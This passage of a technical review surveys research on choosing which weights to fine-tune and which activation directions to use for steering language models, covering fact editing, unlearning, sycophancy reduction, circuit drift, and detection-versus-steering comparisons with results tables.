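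Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, was an early target. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. Their method, supervised pinpoint tuning, finds the modules that most affect this behavior, less than 5% of the total, and fine-tunes only those. They report that it reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did, with little or no loss of general ability. *A Few Bad Neurons* uses probes and sparse autoencoders to pick the 3% of MLP neurons that best predict sycophancy, and trains only those.

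These results show that training a small part of a model can be enough to correct a behavior. Judging whether the diagnosis found a better part than chance would requires a comparison with random parts of the same size. In several of the trials below, random parts did surprisingly well.

### Training the layers that look facts up

The best evidence that a diagnosis can guide training comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, in which Guo, Syed and colleagues separated two stages of factual recall. During fact lookup, MLP layers add information about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, to the residual stream. During extraction, later heads and MLP layers read that information and turn it into an answer in the required format. The researchers suspected that causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the output, would mostly find the extraction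 stage.

The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The main dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. One task was to change the sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, and another was to make the models associate every player of one sport with golf. The experiments also inserted 16 or 64 false facts from CounterFact.

To find the lookup layers for sports, they trained a probe on each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were MLP layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such a probe, so they used patching to find first the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

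The trial compared training the lookup layers with training components selected by causal tracing and attribution patching, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections all had the same number of weights. The training loss rewarded the new answers on the edited facts, the old answers on other facts, and good predictions of ordinary text.

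On prompts worded like those in training, nearly all selections of weights worked about equally well, but the results differed when the researchers asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form. After the edits to facts about individual athletes, models in which only the lookup layers were trained chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models in which the trained weights were those picked by causal tracing or all the weights.

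A related task was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct answer, and their accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Weights trained | True answer, training format | True answer, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
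| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

When attribution patching was used to locate the parts to train, the fact seemed completely erased, but the model still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training had apparently blocked only one route from the stored fact to the output. The lookup layers are closer to the bottleneck that the formal argument requires, because information that never enters the residual stream is unavailable in any format.

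The weights each method selected support this explanation. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the MLP weights involved in extraction but only 9% of those involved in lookup. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively.

Full training was a stronger baseline than the tracing methods. If the multiple-choice questions offered the same four sports as the editing tasks, full training had already reduced the model's accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing. The row for random components is not very informative, because training them barely changed the answers even in the original format. Guo and colleagues also tuned learning rates only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, and reused causal tracing's rates for the random components.

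Random MLP layers are a fairer control because they were trained with the learning rates tuned for the lookup layers. Training the lookup layers gave better results on multiple-choice questions in all four editing tasks, so the advantage doesn't come merely from training MLP layers instead of attention.

The researchers then tested whether the old facts would return. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport gives almost no information about another's, so any recovery suggests that the edit had hidden the facts without removing them. Models edited using causal tracing regained as much as 63% of their lost accuracy, while those edited in the lookup layers regained only about 20%. Editing the full model, all MLP layers or either random selection worked about as well here as editing the lookup layers,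 so this test is stronger evidence against using causal tracing to choose what to train than for using the lookup diagnosis. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7%.

The paraphrase results also had one exception, when the researchers edited 64 CounterFact facts in four batches of 16. Training random components then worked better than training the lookup layers, though training the lookup layers still gave the best results on multiple choice.

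These results agree with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is a poor guide to editing facts. They also show that a different diagnosis of the same facts can be useful, one that identifies where the model first adds the information rather than which components most affect one particular output.

### Circuits that move during training

A diagnosis describes the model before training, but training may change which parts perform the task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned the models on one task, such as arithmetic or judging a sentence's sentiment, while also training them to keep their ability on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They mapped the task's circuit again at each stage.

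To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in the causal effect I of every connection:

circuit distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|

A connection whose effect falls from 0.8 to 0.3 adds 0.5 to the distance. The circuits changed on every task, even when the researchers used only examples that the model already answered correctly.

Attention usually moved more than the MLP layers. On induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern (completing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after "Vernon Dursley"), attention moved about twice as far as the MLP layers. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, it moved nearly three times as far, though both moved less than on induction. But when the task was to complete sentences with the right gendered pronoun, the MLP layers moved slightly more.

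Some of this movement may be noise in the mapping, which was least repeatable where the circuits appeared to move most. Circuits found from two random fifths of the same data, at the same point in training, had a rank correlation of 0.66 for attention on induction and 0.94 for MLP layers on zsRE.

Guided training trained only the 800 components that circuit discovery had ranked highest, about a fifth of the total, and froze the rest. Each component was a single weight matrix, such as one in an attention head. The random control trained 800 other components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, guided training did better than full training but had no substantial advantage over the random control.

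Chen and colleagues argue that the localization was out of date, because training can change which components perform a task. If training would naturally shift a task from components B1 and B2 to A1 and A2, freezing everything except B1 and B2 prevents the shift. How well the arithmetic training itself worked is unclear. The paper reports that accuracy never rose above its starting level in this trial, but elsewhere it lists a gain of 33 points from full fine-tuning on the same task.

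They also compared the three kinds of training on unlearning. The two targets were WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and induction. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the target, and retained ability as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Target | Measure | Full training | Random components | Circuit components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Forgetting | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.736 |
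| WMDP-Bio | Retained ability | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.457 |
| Induction | Forgetting | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Induction | Retained ability | 0.324 | 0.359 | 0.367 |

On WMDP-Bio, guided training improved forgetting by 0.051 over full training, and the random control improved it by 0.031. On induction, guided training gained 0.082 and the random control gained 0.079. Most of the benefit on both tasks therefore came from training fewer components.

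The remaining advantage of 0.020 on WMDP-Bio is hard to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a forgetting score of 0.75. All three kinds of training came close to that score, which left little room for one to do much better than another. The researchers ran five seeds and describe the variation as narrow, but they report only representative results, so readers can't check whether 0.020 is larger than the variation between seeds.

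They call the success of localization in earlier unlearning and editing work an "illusion of effectiveness" because, they argue, those studies chose tasks that rely on MLP layers, whose circuits barely change during training. The phrase seems too strong. If the located parts stay important throughout training, localization does help with those tasks, even if it fails on others.

Their next experiment suggests that location can matter for skills too. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, mapped the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. This substantially improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, which shows that the earlier failure on arithmetic came at least partly from choosing the wrong components. The procedure doesn't save a training run, because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

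Larger circuits also restored the advantage over random selection. The best results came from circuits of 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total, so training them is close to full fine-tuning.

### No advantage over random masks in a small trial

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler comparison with their software library, CircuitKIT. They trained 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's components on 500 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and tested the model on 300 others. Its accuracy before training was 41.3%.

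| Method used to choose components | Chosen components | Random components | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit, which learns a mask | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Attribution patching | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Taylor score, from work on shrinking networks | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The chosen components beat random ones by at most 3 points, or nine of the 300 questions. The standard error of each accuracy is about 2.7 points, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the chosen components did worse than random ones by an average of 0.1 points.

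Freezing weights did protect the model's general ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.05 before training and 14.2 to 22.0 after full training. It was at most 14.1 after training only the weights in a mask, whether the mask was chosen or random.

The table covers one model, one dataset and one random seed, and the wider set of 16 adds only one more model. This is evidence against a large advantage in this setting, but it doesn't rule out an advantage elsewhere.

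Location mattered far more when Seth and colleagues removed components from the same model instead of training them. After they removed 30% of its heads and MLP blocks, the model kept 98.6% of its BoolQ accuracy when IBCircuit chose what to remove and 51.9% when the choice was random. Training can adapt whichever weights it is given, but a model cannot compensate for losing a component it needs unless another component can take over. However, across ten selection methods, the better a method's components reproduced the model's behavior under patching, the less accuracy the model kept after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78).

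### Choosing weights by their training gradients

Fine-tuning follows gradients, so a diagnosis meant to guide it can measure gradients directly. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but to estimate how much an activation contributes to the model's current behavior. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) instead used them to look for the weights that would learn most from training.

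One trial used LoRA, where the weight change is B·A, and kept A random and frozen, started B at zero, and trained only k of B's entries. At the start, no entry of B affects the output, so ablating any of them would show no effect, as with the idle path in the two-path network.

To rank the entries, the researchers computed each one's gradient g on a small set of examples before training and tried two scores:

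S = |average of g|

F = average of g²

An entry with gradients of +2, +2, +2 and +2 on four examples has S = 2 and F = 4. If the gradients are instead +2, −2, +2 and −2, F is still 4, but S is 0 because the positive and negative gradients cancel. Fifty examples were enough for a stable ranking, and scoring took under ten seconds.

The results depended on whether the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests for supervised fine-tuning, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, for reinforcement learning.

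| Training, model and test | Before training | Random entries | Highest S | Highest F | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 70.9% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
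| Reinforcement, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

In the most extreme case, training the 10,000 highest-scoring entries of Qwen2.5-1.5B did as well as full LoRA, while training 10,000 random entries achieved almost nothing. The advantage was usually smaller in models that already had instruction training. In the supervised case, the choice of entries made little difference.

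Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients are from step to step. A weight that moves by 1 in the same direction at each of 100 training steps ends up 100 from where it started, but if the directions are random, it typically ends up only about 10 away. In supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen models on MATH, gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so they pointed in broadly the same direction. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04. Most weights then make little net progress, so it becomes important to train the few whose gradients stay consistent.

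This may also explain why training random components worked so well for Seth and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues. Both used supervised training, which provides a steady gradient, and with a steady gradient almost any sufficiently large set of weights can learn the task.

The random control did not match the locations of the entries with the highest S. It drew entries uniformly from all the adapters, and about 84% of those entries belong to MLP matrices. In Qwen2.5-7B, over 80% of the entries with the highest S were in attention, and they were mostly in the first five layers. Starting from a different random A changed which entries scored highest but not which layers and matrices they came from. The choice of layers and matrices may therefore matter much more than the particular entries. A control that drew random entries from the same layers and matrices in the same proportions would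 test this.

The researchers also checked whether the scores identify weights that matter after training. They zeroed entries in fully trained adapters, starting with those with the highest F. In all four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell faster than when they zeroed random entries, and the gap reached 12.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH.

### Copying weights between paired models

Another way to match the diagnosis to a weight change is to copy weights between models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model, gave both the same input, and measured how much of the difference between the models disappeared:

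effect = (F(base with copied weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

F measures how closely an activation in a chosen layer matches the direction that represents the instruction. The researchers found this direction by taking the tuned model's average activation with the instruction and subtracting its average activation without it. If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron, that neuron's effect is 0.2.

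The experiments covered six instructions, including one to answer in capital letters, and also included ordinary activation patching between the two models. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to MLP neurons in early layers. For the capital-letters instruction, ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more.

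The heads seem to pass on a signal that the neurons help create, and they seem necessary but not sufficient for the behavior. Sun and colleagues traced the 20 most important heads back to the neurons that supply them, and weight patching had also found about 35% of those neurons. If a developer trained only the heads, the signal they pass on could be missing.

Exact weight patching took about 25 hours per instruction to test every neuron in the three-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate, which multiplies the difference in each weight between the two models by that weight's effect on F, took six seconds and found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by exact patching. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the overlap was only 49%.

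The method needs a second model that already has the desired behavior, so it locates where an earlier correction took effect, which can help developers transfer that correction to another model. Sun and colleagues used the scores to merge models specialized in instructions, mathematics and code, giving each specialist more influence over the components where its scores were highest. This produced the best overall average among the merging methods they compared. Those comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right components and how much from weighting components unevenly.

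### Does localization work better for knowledge than for skills?

Chen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the favorable and unfavorable trials, proposing that localization helps with factual knowledge but not with skills that rely on attention. They argue that factual knowledge is held mostly in MLP layers and stays in place during training, while those skills move. The success with lookup layers fits this proposal, as does the null result on BoolQ if reading a passage counts mainly as a skill. Their unlearning trials also fit, but they compare only one task of each kind, and in both tasks the located components have only a small advantage over random ones.

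However, Guo and colleagues also restricted causal tracing and attribution patching to MLP layers, and the layers these methods selected still did worse than the lookup layers on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing barely predicted how well fine-tuning MLP layers would change a fact. A diagnosis is therefore not necessarily useful just because the model stores knowledge in MLP layers.

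Localization can also be useful when the located parts are mostly in attention. The entries that Sehanobish and Lovering chose for mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B were mostly there, and training them gave about 20 points higher accuracy on MATH-500 than training random entries. In supervised training of the same model on general instructions, the choice of entries made almost no difference. The training method and the task both changed between these results, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone, but the distinction between MLP layers and attention doesn't predict it.

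Knowledge and skills also don't divide neatly between MLP layers and attention. Following an instruction to write in capital letters is a skill, but the weights that did most to restore it belonged to MLP neurons.

A better predictor of success may be whether the diagnosis measures something the correction has to change. The lookup layers supply the fact for every question format, and gradient scores identify weights that training can move consistently. Causal tracing identifies parts that matter for one output of the existing model, but training can often change that output through other parts.

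Differences in testing may explain some of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues found little difference between locations on prompts worded like those in training, but a large difference when they changed the format. Seth and colleagues tested BoolQ accuracy on new questions of the same type they had trained on, and Chen and colleagues compared accuracy on the trained tasks. Their guided and random corrections may be equally good, or they may differ in how well they carry over to other formats. To find out, researchers could correct both a fact and a skill with guided and random masks of equal size, then test each correction in a format absent from training.

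## Tests of whether directions that detect a behavior can change it

In the training trials, researchers chose which weights to train and left gradient descent to find the change. To steer a model, they must also supply the change, and they usually take it from a diagnosis, as a direction that separates activations with the behavior from activations without it. A classifier's weights can be a poor choice because they also cancel noise, but a difference of means or an SAE feature might work. Several studies have tested this by measuring detection and steering on the same behavior.

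Most of them score detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random example of the behavior above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some also measure the angle between the detection direction d and the control direction c through its cosine,

cos(d, c) = (d·c) / (|d|·|c|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is about 0.02 for a model that represents each token with 2,304 numbers.

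### Code fences around JSON

When a user asks the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wraps its answer in code fences, the marks that set off code in a chat window. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that detects this behavior and removes it. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the residual stream by a vector for that token. To get the direction, they subtracted the vector for a fence from the vector for an opening brace, the character that begins bare JSON.

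They added this direction at layers 20 to 25, where the model's first token becomes fixed. At a strength of 3.5, every answer to a set of simple arithmetic questions lost its fences and remained valid and correct. Below a strength of 2.5, nothing changed. The vector that removed the fences was only 0.6% as long as the activations, and none of 100 random directions of the same length had this effect. Patching also implicated these layers, since copying their activations from a run without fences removed the fences in all ten trials. An activation's projection onto the direction also detected almost perfectly whether the answer would have fences.

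Detection and control agree partly by construction, because this direction measures how much the model favors a brace over a fence as its next token. Reading it shows which one the model will write, and adding to it changes that choice. Galeone and colleagues also built a detector in the usual way, from the difference between average activations with and without fences, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. They acknowledge that the detection and control directions coincide only because they used one vector for both. Their result therefore shows that a control direction can be a good detector, but starting with the usual detector would not have led to the control direction.

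### Questions about things that don't exist

The second behavior Galeone and colleagues studied was fabrication. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the same model usually invents one. They wanted it to refuse, and compared 50 questions about invented entities with 50 about real ones.

Linear probes separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onward, as did the output of a single attention head in layer 9. The length of the name's embedding alone, before any layer processes it, classified 83% of the questions correctly, so some of the difference lies in the names themselves. But the same attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones (AUC 0.993), which suggests that the model represents how familiar an entity is.

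The detectors differed widely when the researchers tried to use them for control:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the difference between average activations for invented and real entities | More fabrication |
| Add a detection direction built from the vectors of chosen output tokens | Fabrication falls from about 70% to about 40%, with no real question refused |
| Amplify, up to 50 times, an SAE feature that is active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones | No change in refusals |
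| Ablate the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separate the groups | No change |

An ablation shows why a perfect detector could have so little influence. For the Norlandia question, the activations at layer 25 already gave "Nor", the start of the country's name, a probability of about 99% as the next token. The rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detection direction. Removing that part left the prediction essentially unchanged, so the next token did not depend on the information the detector read at that layer.

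### What the angle of 83 degrees measures

Galeone and colleagues compared the two detectors with a refusal direction that was also built from output tokens. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the token-based detector, an angle of about 83 degrees, and −0.06 with the difference of averages. The detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with refusal.

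The figure of 0.12 may owe a good deal to the choice of words. The token-based detector adds up five cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracts five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). The refusal direction adds "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracts "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The lists share three tokens. "I" and "The" have the same sign in both directions, while "It" has opposite signs. If all token vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the overlap alone would give

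cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) · √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

Real token vectors don't meet these conditions exactly, so the close match could be a coincidence. The match still weakens one of the paper's arguments. Galeone and colleagues used the same words in every model, and the same words would produce the same overlap each time. Their choice of tokens could therefore explain why the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, a consistency they take as evidence against that explanation. The value of −0.06 is more informative because the detector in that comparison comes from activations alone.

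They also tried to bridge the gap by turning the token-based detector 15 degrees toward refusal:

d_rotated = cos 15°·d + sin 15°·r = 0.966·d + 0.259·r

Here r is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to d. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for entities with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. This is a useful correction, but the rotation may have contributed little to it. The test on new questions did not include the unrotated detector. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 (85%) with the unrotated detector and 18 (90%) with the rotated one.

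The angle between a model's detection and refusal directions is also a poor guide to how the model behaves. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused every question about an invented entity and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused 40%, although the angle in both models was about the same as in Gemma. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine of this angle doesn't predict how steerable a behavior is.

### Trivia answers that steering didn't correct

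A refusal is much the same response to every invented name, so a single vector can plausibly produce it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which the steered model had to replace a wrong answer with the right one. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to predict from the activations which answers would be wrong. They then added the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers at one layer, at the last position before the answer, trying three strengths in each direction.

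None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. The tested method clearly failed, but this is only weak evidence about detection and control in general, because the directions came from poor detectors and a direction from a better one might have a different effect. The probes' best AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.73, and in five of the seven models, the model's confidence in its own words identified wrong answers better than the probe did.

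A vector that is the same for every question can't supply the right answer to each one. At best, it could make a model use knowledge that it has but fails to express. Li and colleagues' truthfulness vectors seem to have done a little of this, since they slightly raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on questions from the same dataset. But they acted on many attention heads at every generated token, a much broader intervention than a single change at one layer.

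Roy and colleagues allow that the probes may have found something that merely accompanies wrong answers, or that the intervention may have been badly calibrated. Adding a vector already known to change the models' answers, at the same place and strengths, would help distinguish these explanations. If that vector also had no effect, the intervention would be at fault.

The probes could still serve as an early warning. In the larger models, they tended to work best before the first word of the answer, when there is no output from which to measure confidence. A developer could use that signal to send a question elsewhere, even if steering could not correct the answer.

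### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the opposite reason to distrust the angle, because a detector nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors steered about as well as they did. Pan, Barron and colleagues wanted to control how much a model's answers about climate change emphasize accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to the future. For each value, they trained a probe to recognize questions that involve it. They also made a contrast vector by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt to adopt a persona that holds the value.

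In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosines between the probes and the contrast vectors were between 0.01 and 0.09. Pan and colleagues describe the probe directions as "causally inert" and use only the contrast vectors in their final method. Their steering results, from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, don't support that description. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which put more emphasis on a given value, so 50% means no effect:

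| Vector added | Target value emphasized more | Other values emphasized more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 55.5% | 49.7% | +5.8 |
| Contrast vector | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 |
| Contrast vector, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 |

The probes steered about as well as the ordinary contrast vectors, though neither had much effect.

Two perpendicular vectors can have the same steering effect. Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and its output is y = h₁, so h₂ has no effect on it. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, since 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, but adding either one to the activations raises y by 1. Steering depends on how far a vector moves the activations along directions that affect the output, so two vectors can have the same effect while differing in every other direction. An angle near 90 degrees between a detector and a known control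 direction therefore doesn't prove that the detector can't steer the model.

Another difference between the two kinds of vector is that a probe for questions about social justice detects a topic in the user's message, while the contrast vector represents an attitude in the model's reply. A question about who should pay for flood defenses involves justice whether or not the reply emphasizes it. One would therefore expect near-zero cosines between such directions even in a model where detecting an attitude and producing it were closely linked.

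The last row of the table shows a correction for off-target effects. The contrast vectors resembled one another, with cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 in the smaller model, so steering toward one value also pushed toward the rest. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8. Adding the first moves the activations by 1 along the first and by 0.8 along the second. Adding 2.78 times the first and subtracting 2.22 times the second instead moves them by 2.78 − 0.8·2.22 = 1 along the first and by 0.8·2.78 − 2.22 = 0 along the second. For any number of vectors, the right amounts are

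amounts = G⁻¹·w

where w lists the wanted movements and G contains the vectors' inner products with one another. The correction more than doubled the net effect, mainly by reducing emphasis on the other values. Simply instructing the model to emphasize the value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the 14.0 points of corrected steering.

### Empathy in three models

In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) avoided mismatched definitions by using the same vector to detect and steer the behavior. The behavior was willingness to set aside an assigned goal, such as collecting coins in a game, to help someone in distress. For each tested model, the vector was the difference between its average activations on empathic and unempathic responses. Two other language models wrote the 50 pairs of responses.

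| Model | Best AUC for detection | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 1.000 | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 65.3% |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 94.4%, when adding empathy |

Detection was almost the same in all three models, so it can't account for the differences in steering. The steering figure for Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to remove safety training, leaves out attempts to reduce empathy, which made it produce empty answers, code fragments or one repeated word. Phi-3 and Qwen remained coherent when steered in either direction. A vector can therefore work well for steering in one direction and be useless in the other, and a detector's score would not show this.

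Steering's success also depended on the scenario. In one involving suicide, steering worked only half the time in Phi-3 and Qwen. All three models already showed a lot of empathy in that scenario, so there was less room to increase it.

Within each model, steering worked slightly better at the layers where empathy was detected slightly better. In Qwen, steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at layer 12 (detection AUC 0.964), 62.5% at layer 20 (0.991) and 75% at layer 16 (1.000). Detection might therefore help in choosing a layer, even if it can't predict how well steering will work. But the AUCs come from 15 pairs of texts and the success rates from three scenarios with five samples per setting, so the matching order could easily be due to chance.

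### Vectors that steer without containing the answer

Steering can also work when the relevant information can't be read. *Function vectors* capture a task, such as naming capitals, rather than a property of the text. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran a model on 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and 15 without. Subtracting the second set's average activations at the last token from the first set's gave the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. The experiments covered 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters.

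Nadaf used the *logit lens* to test whether the answer was readable. The lens turns the residual stream at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. An answer counted as found if it was among the ten most likely tokens. Each of the 72 combinations of task and model counted as decodable if the lens found more than 10% of the answers without steering, and as steerable if the function vector produced more than 10% of them.

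| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected steering to fail in many cases where the answer was readable, but that happened in only three. In ten others, steering worked even though the answer was not readable. In one of these, adding a function vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the capital was readable with the lens for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer.

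The vector can't contain the answer, because the same one works for France and Japan. When Nadaf passed function vectors through the lens, the most likely tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. A function vector probably specifies which task to perform, and later layers supply the answer. Function vectors worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones.

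Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few generated tokens, usually five, but the lens was scored only on the answer's first token at the next position. At the last layer, the lens reading is the model's own prediction, so it should show the capital if a steered model names it immediately. Yet for capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the reading stayed below 8% even after steering. This suggests that the model often wrote something else first or began its answer with a token that the scoring didn't recognize.

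Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear network to read the answers, and counted it as successful only if it did clearly better than a control network of the same kind trained on randomly shuffled answers. The network passed this test in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five cases were the same task, naming an object's usual color. There are so few common colors that the control network also got most of its answers into the top ten, which made the test almost impossible to pass. The evidence for steering without any readable answer therefore comes mainly from the remaining two cases.

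### Choosing features by what they do to the output

A single neuron shows why reading and steering can require different vectors. It adds

σ(w_in·h)·w_out

to the residual stream. The vector w_in determines which activations h make the neuron active, and w_out is what it then contributes. Nothing in the architecture makes the two point the same way. An SAE feature has a similar pair, with one vector for computing its activation and another for rebuilding the model's activations. Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which tells them about the first vector, but when they steer, they add the second.

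For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports "John", but Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of when it activates does not mention John. Someone searching such descriptions for a way to control that name would miss the neuron. Conversely, the SAE feature that responded to invented entities in Gemma had a clear description of what activated it but no effect on refusals.

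In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used this distinction to choose which features to steer with. A high input score means that a feature captures a pattern in the text the model reads, and a high output score means that amplifying the feature has an understandable effect on the text the model writes. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods.

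The output score comes from a small intervention, so this remedy replaces a test of detection with a quick test of control. Detection is still useful because researchers can use descriptions of what activates a feature to narrow thousands of candidates to a few, then use the output score to remove those that have no effect.

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), also shows why detecting concepts and steering toward them need separate tests. It ranks methods on both tasks in two sizes of Gemma 2. The difference of means was among the best detectors. Linear probes detected concepts about as well, yet were among the worst at steering. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive on either task, although Arad and colleagues' results suggest that they steered poorly partly because they were chosen by what activates them. One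 method, which learns to detect and steer together, was competitive on both tasks. A method can therefore do both well, but it seems to need training or selection for steering to steer well.

Unlike probes, single neurons can steer a model well despite being weaker detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open-weight models by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. But they steered models about as well as trained methods, without needing training. A developer who compared the tools only by detection might never have tried steering with these neurons.

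A correction can also use two vectors, a detection direction that sets how strongly to push and a control direction that sets where the push goes. ROME and GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model both work this way. Astra's edit was meant to stop the model from repeating itself in mathematical work. Wang and colleagues kept its control direction but trained a new vector to set the strength, and the edit became more effective. A detector used this way only has to indicate when the behavior needs changing, so pushing along its direction doesn't have to change the behavior.

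### One vector that steers toward four tasks

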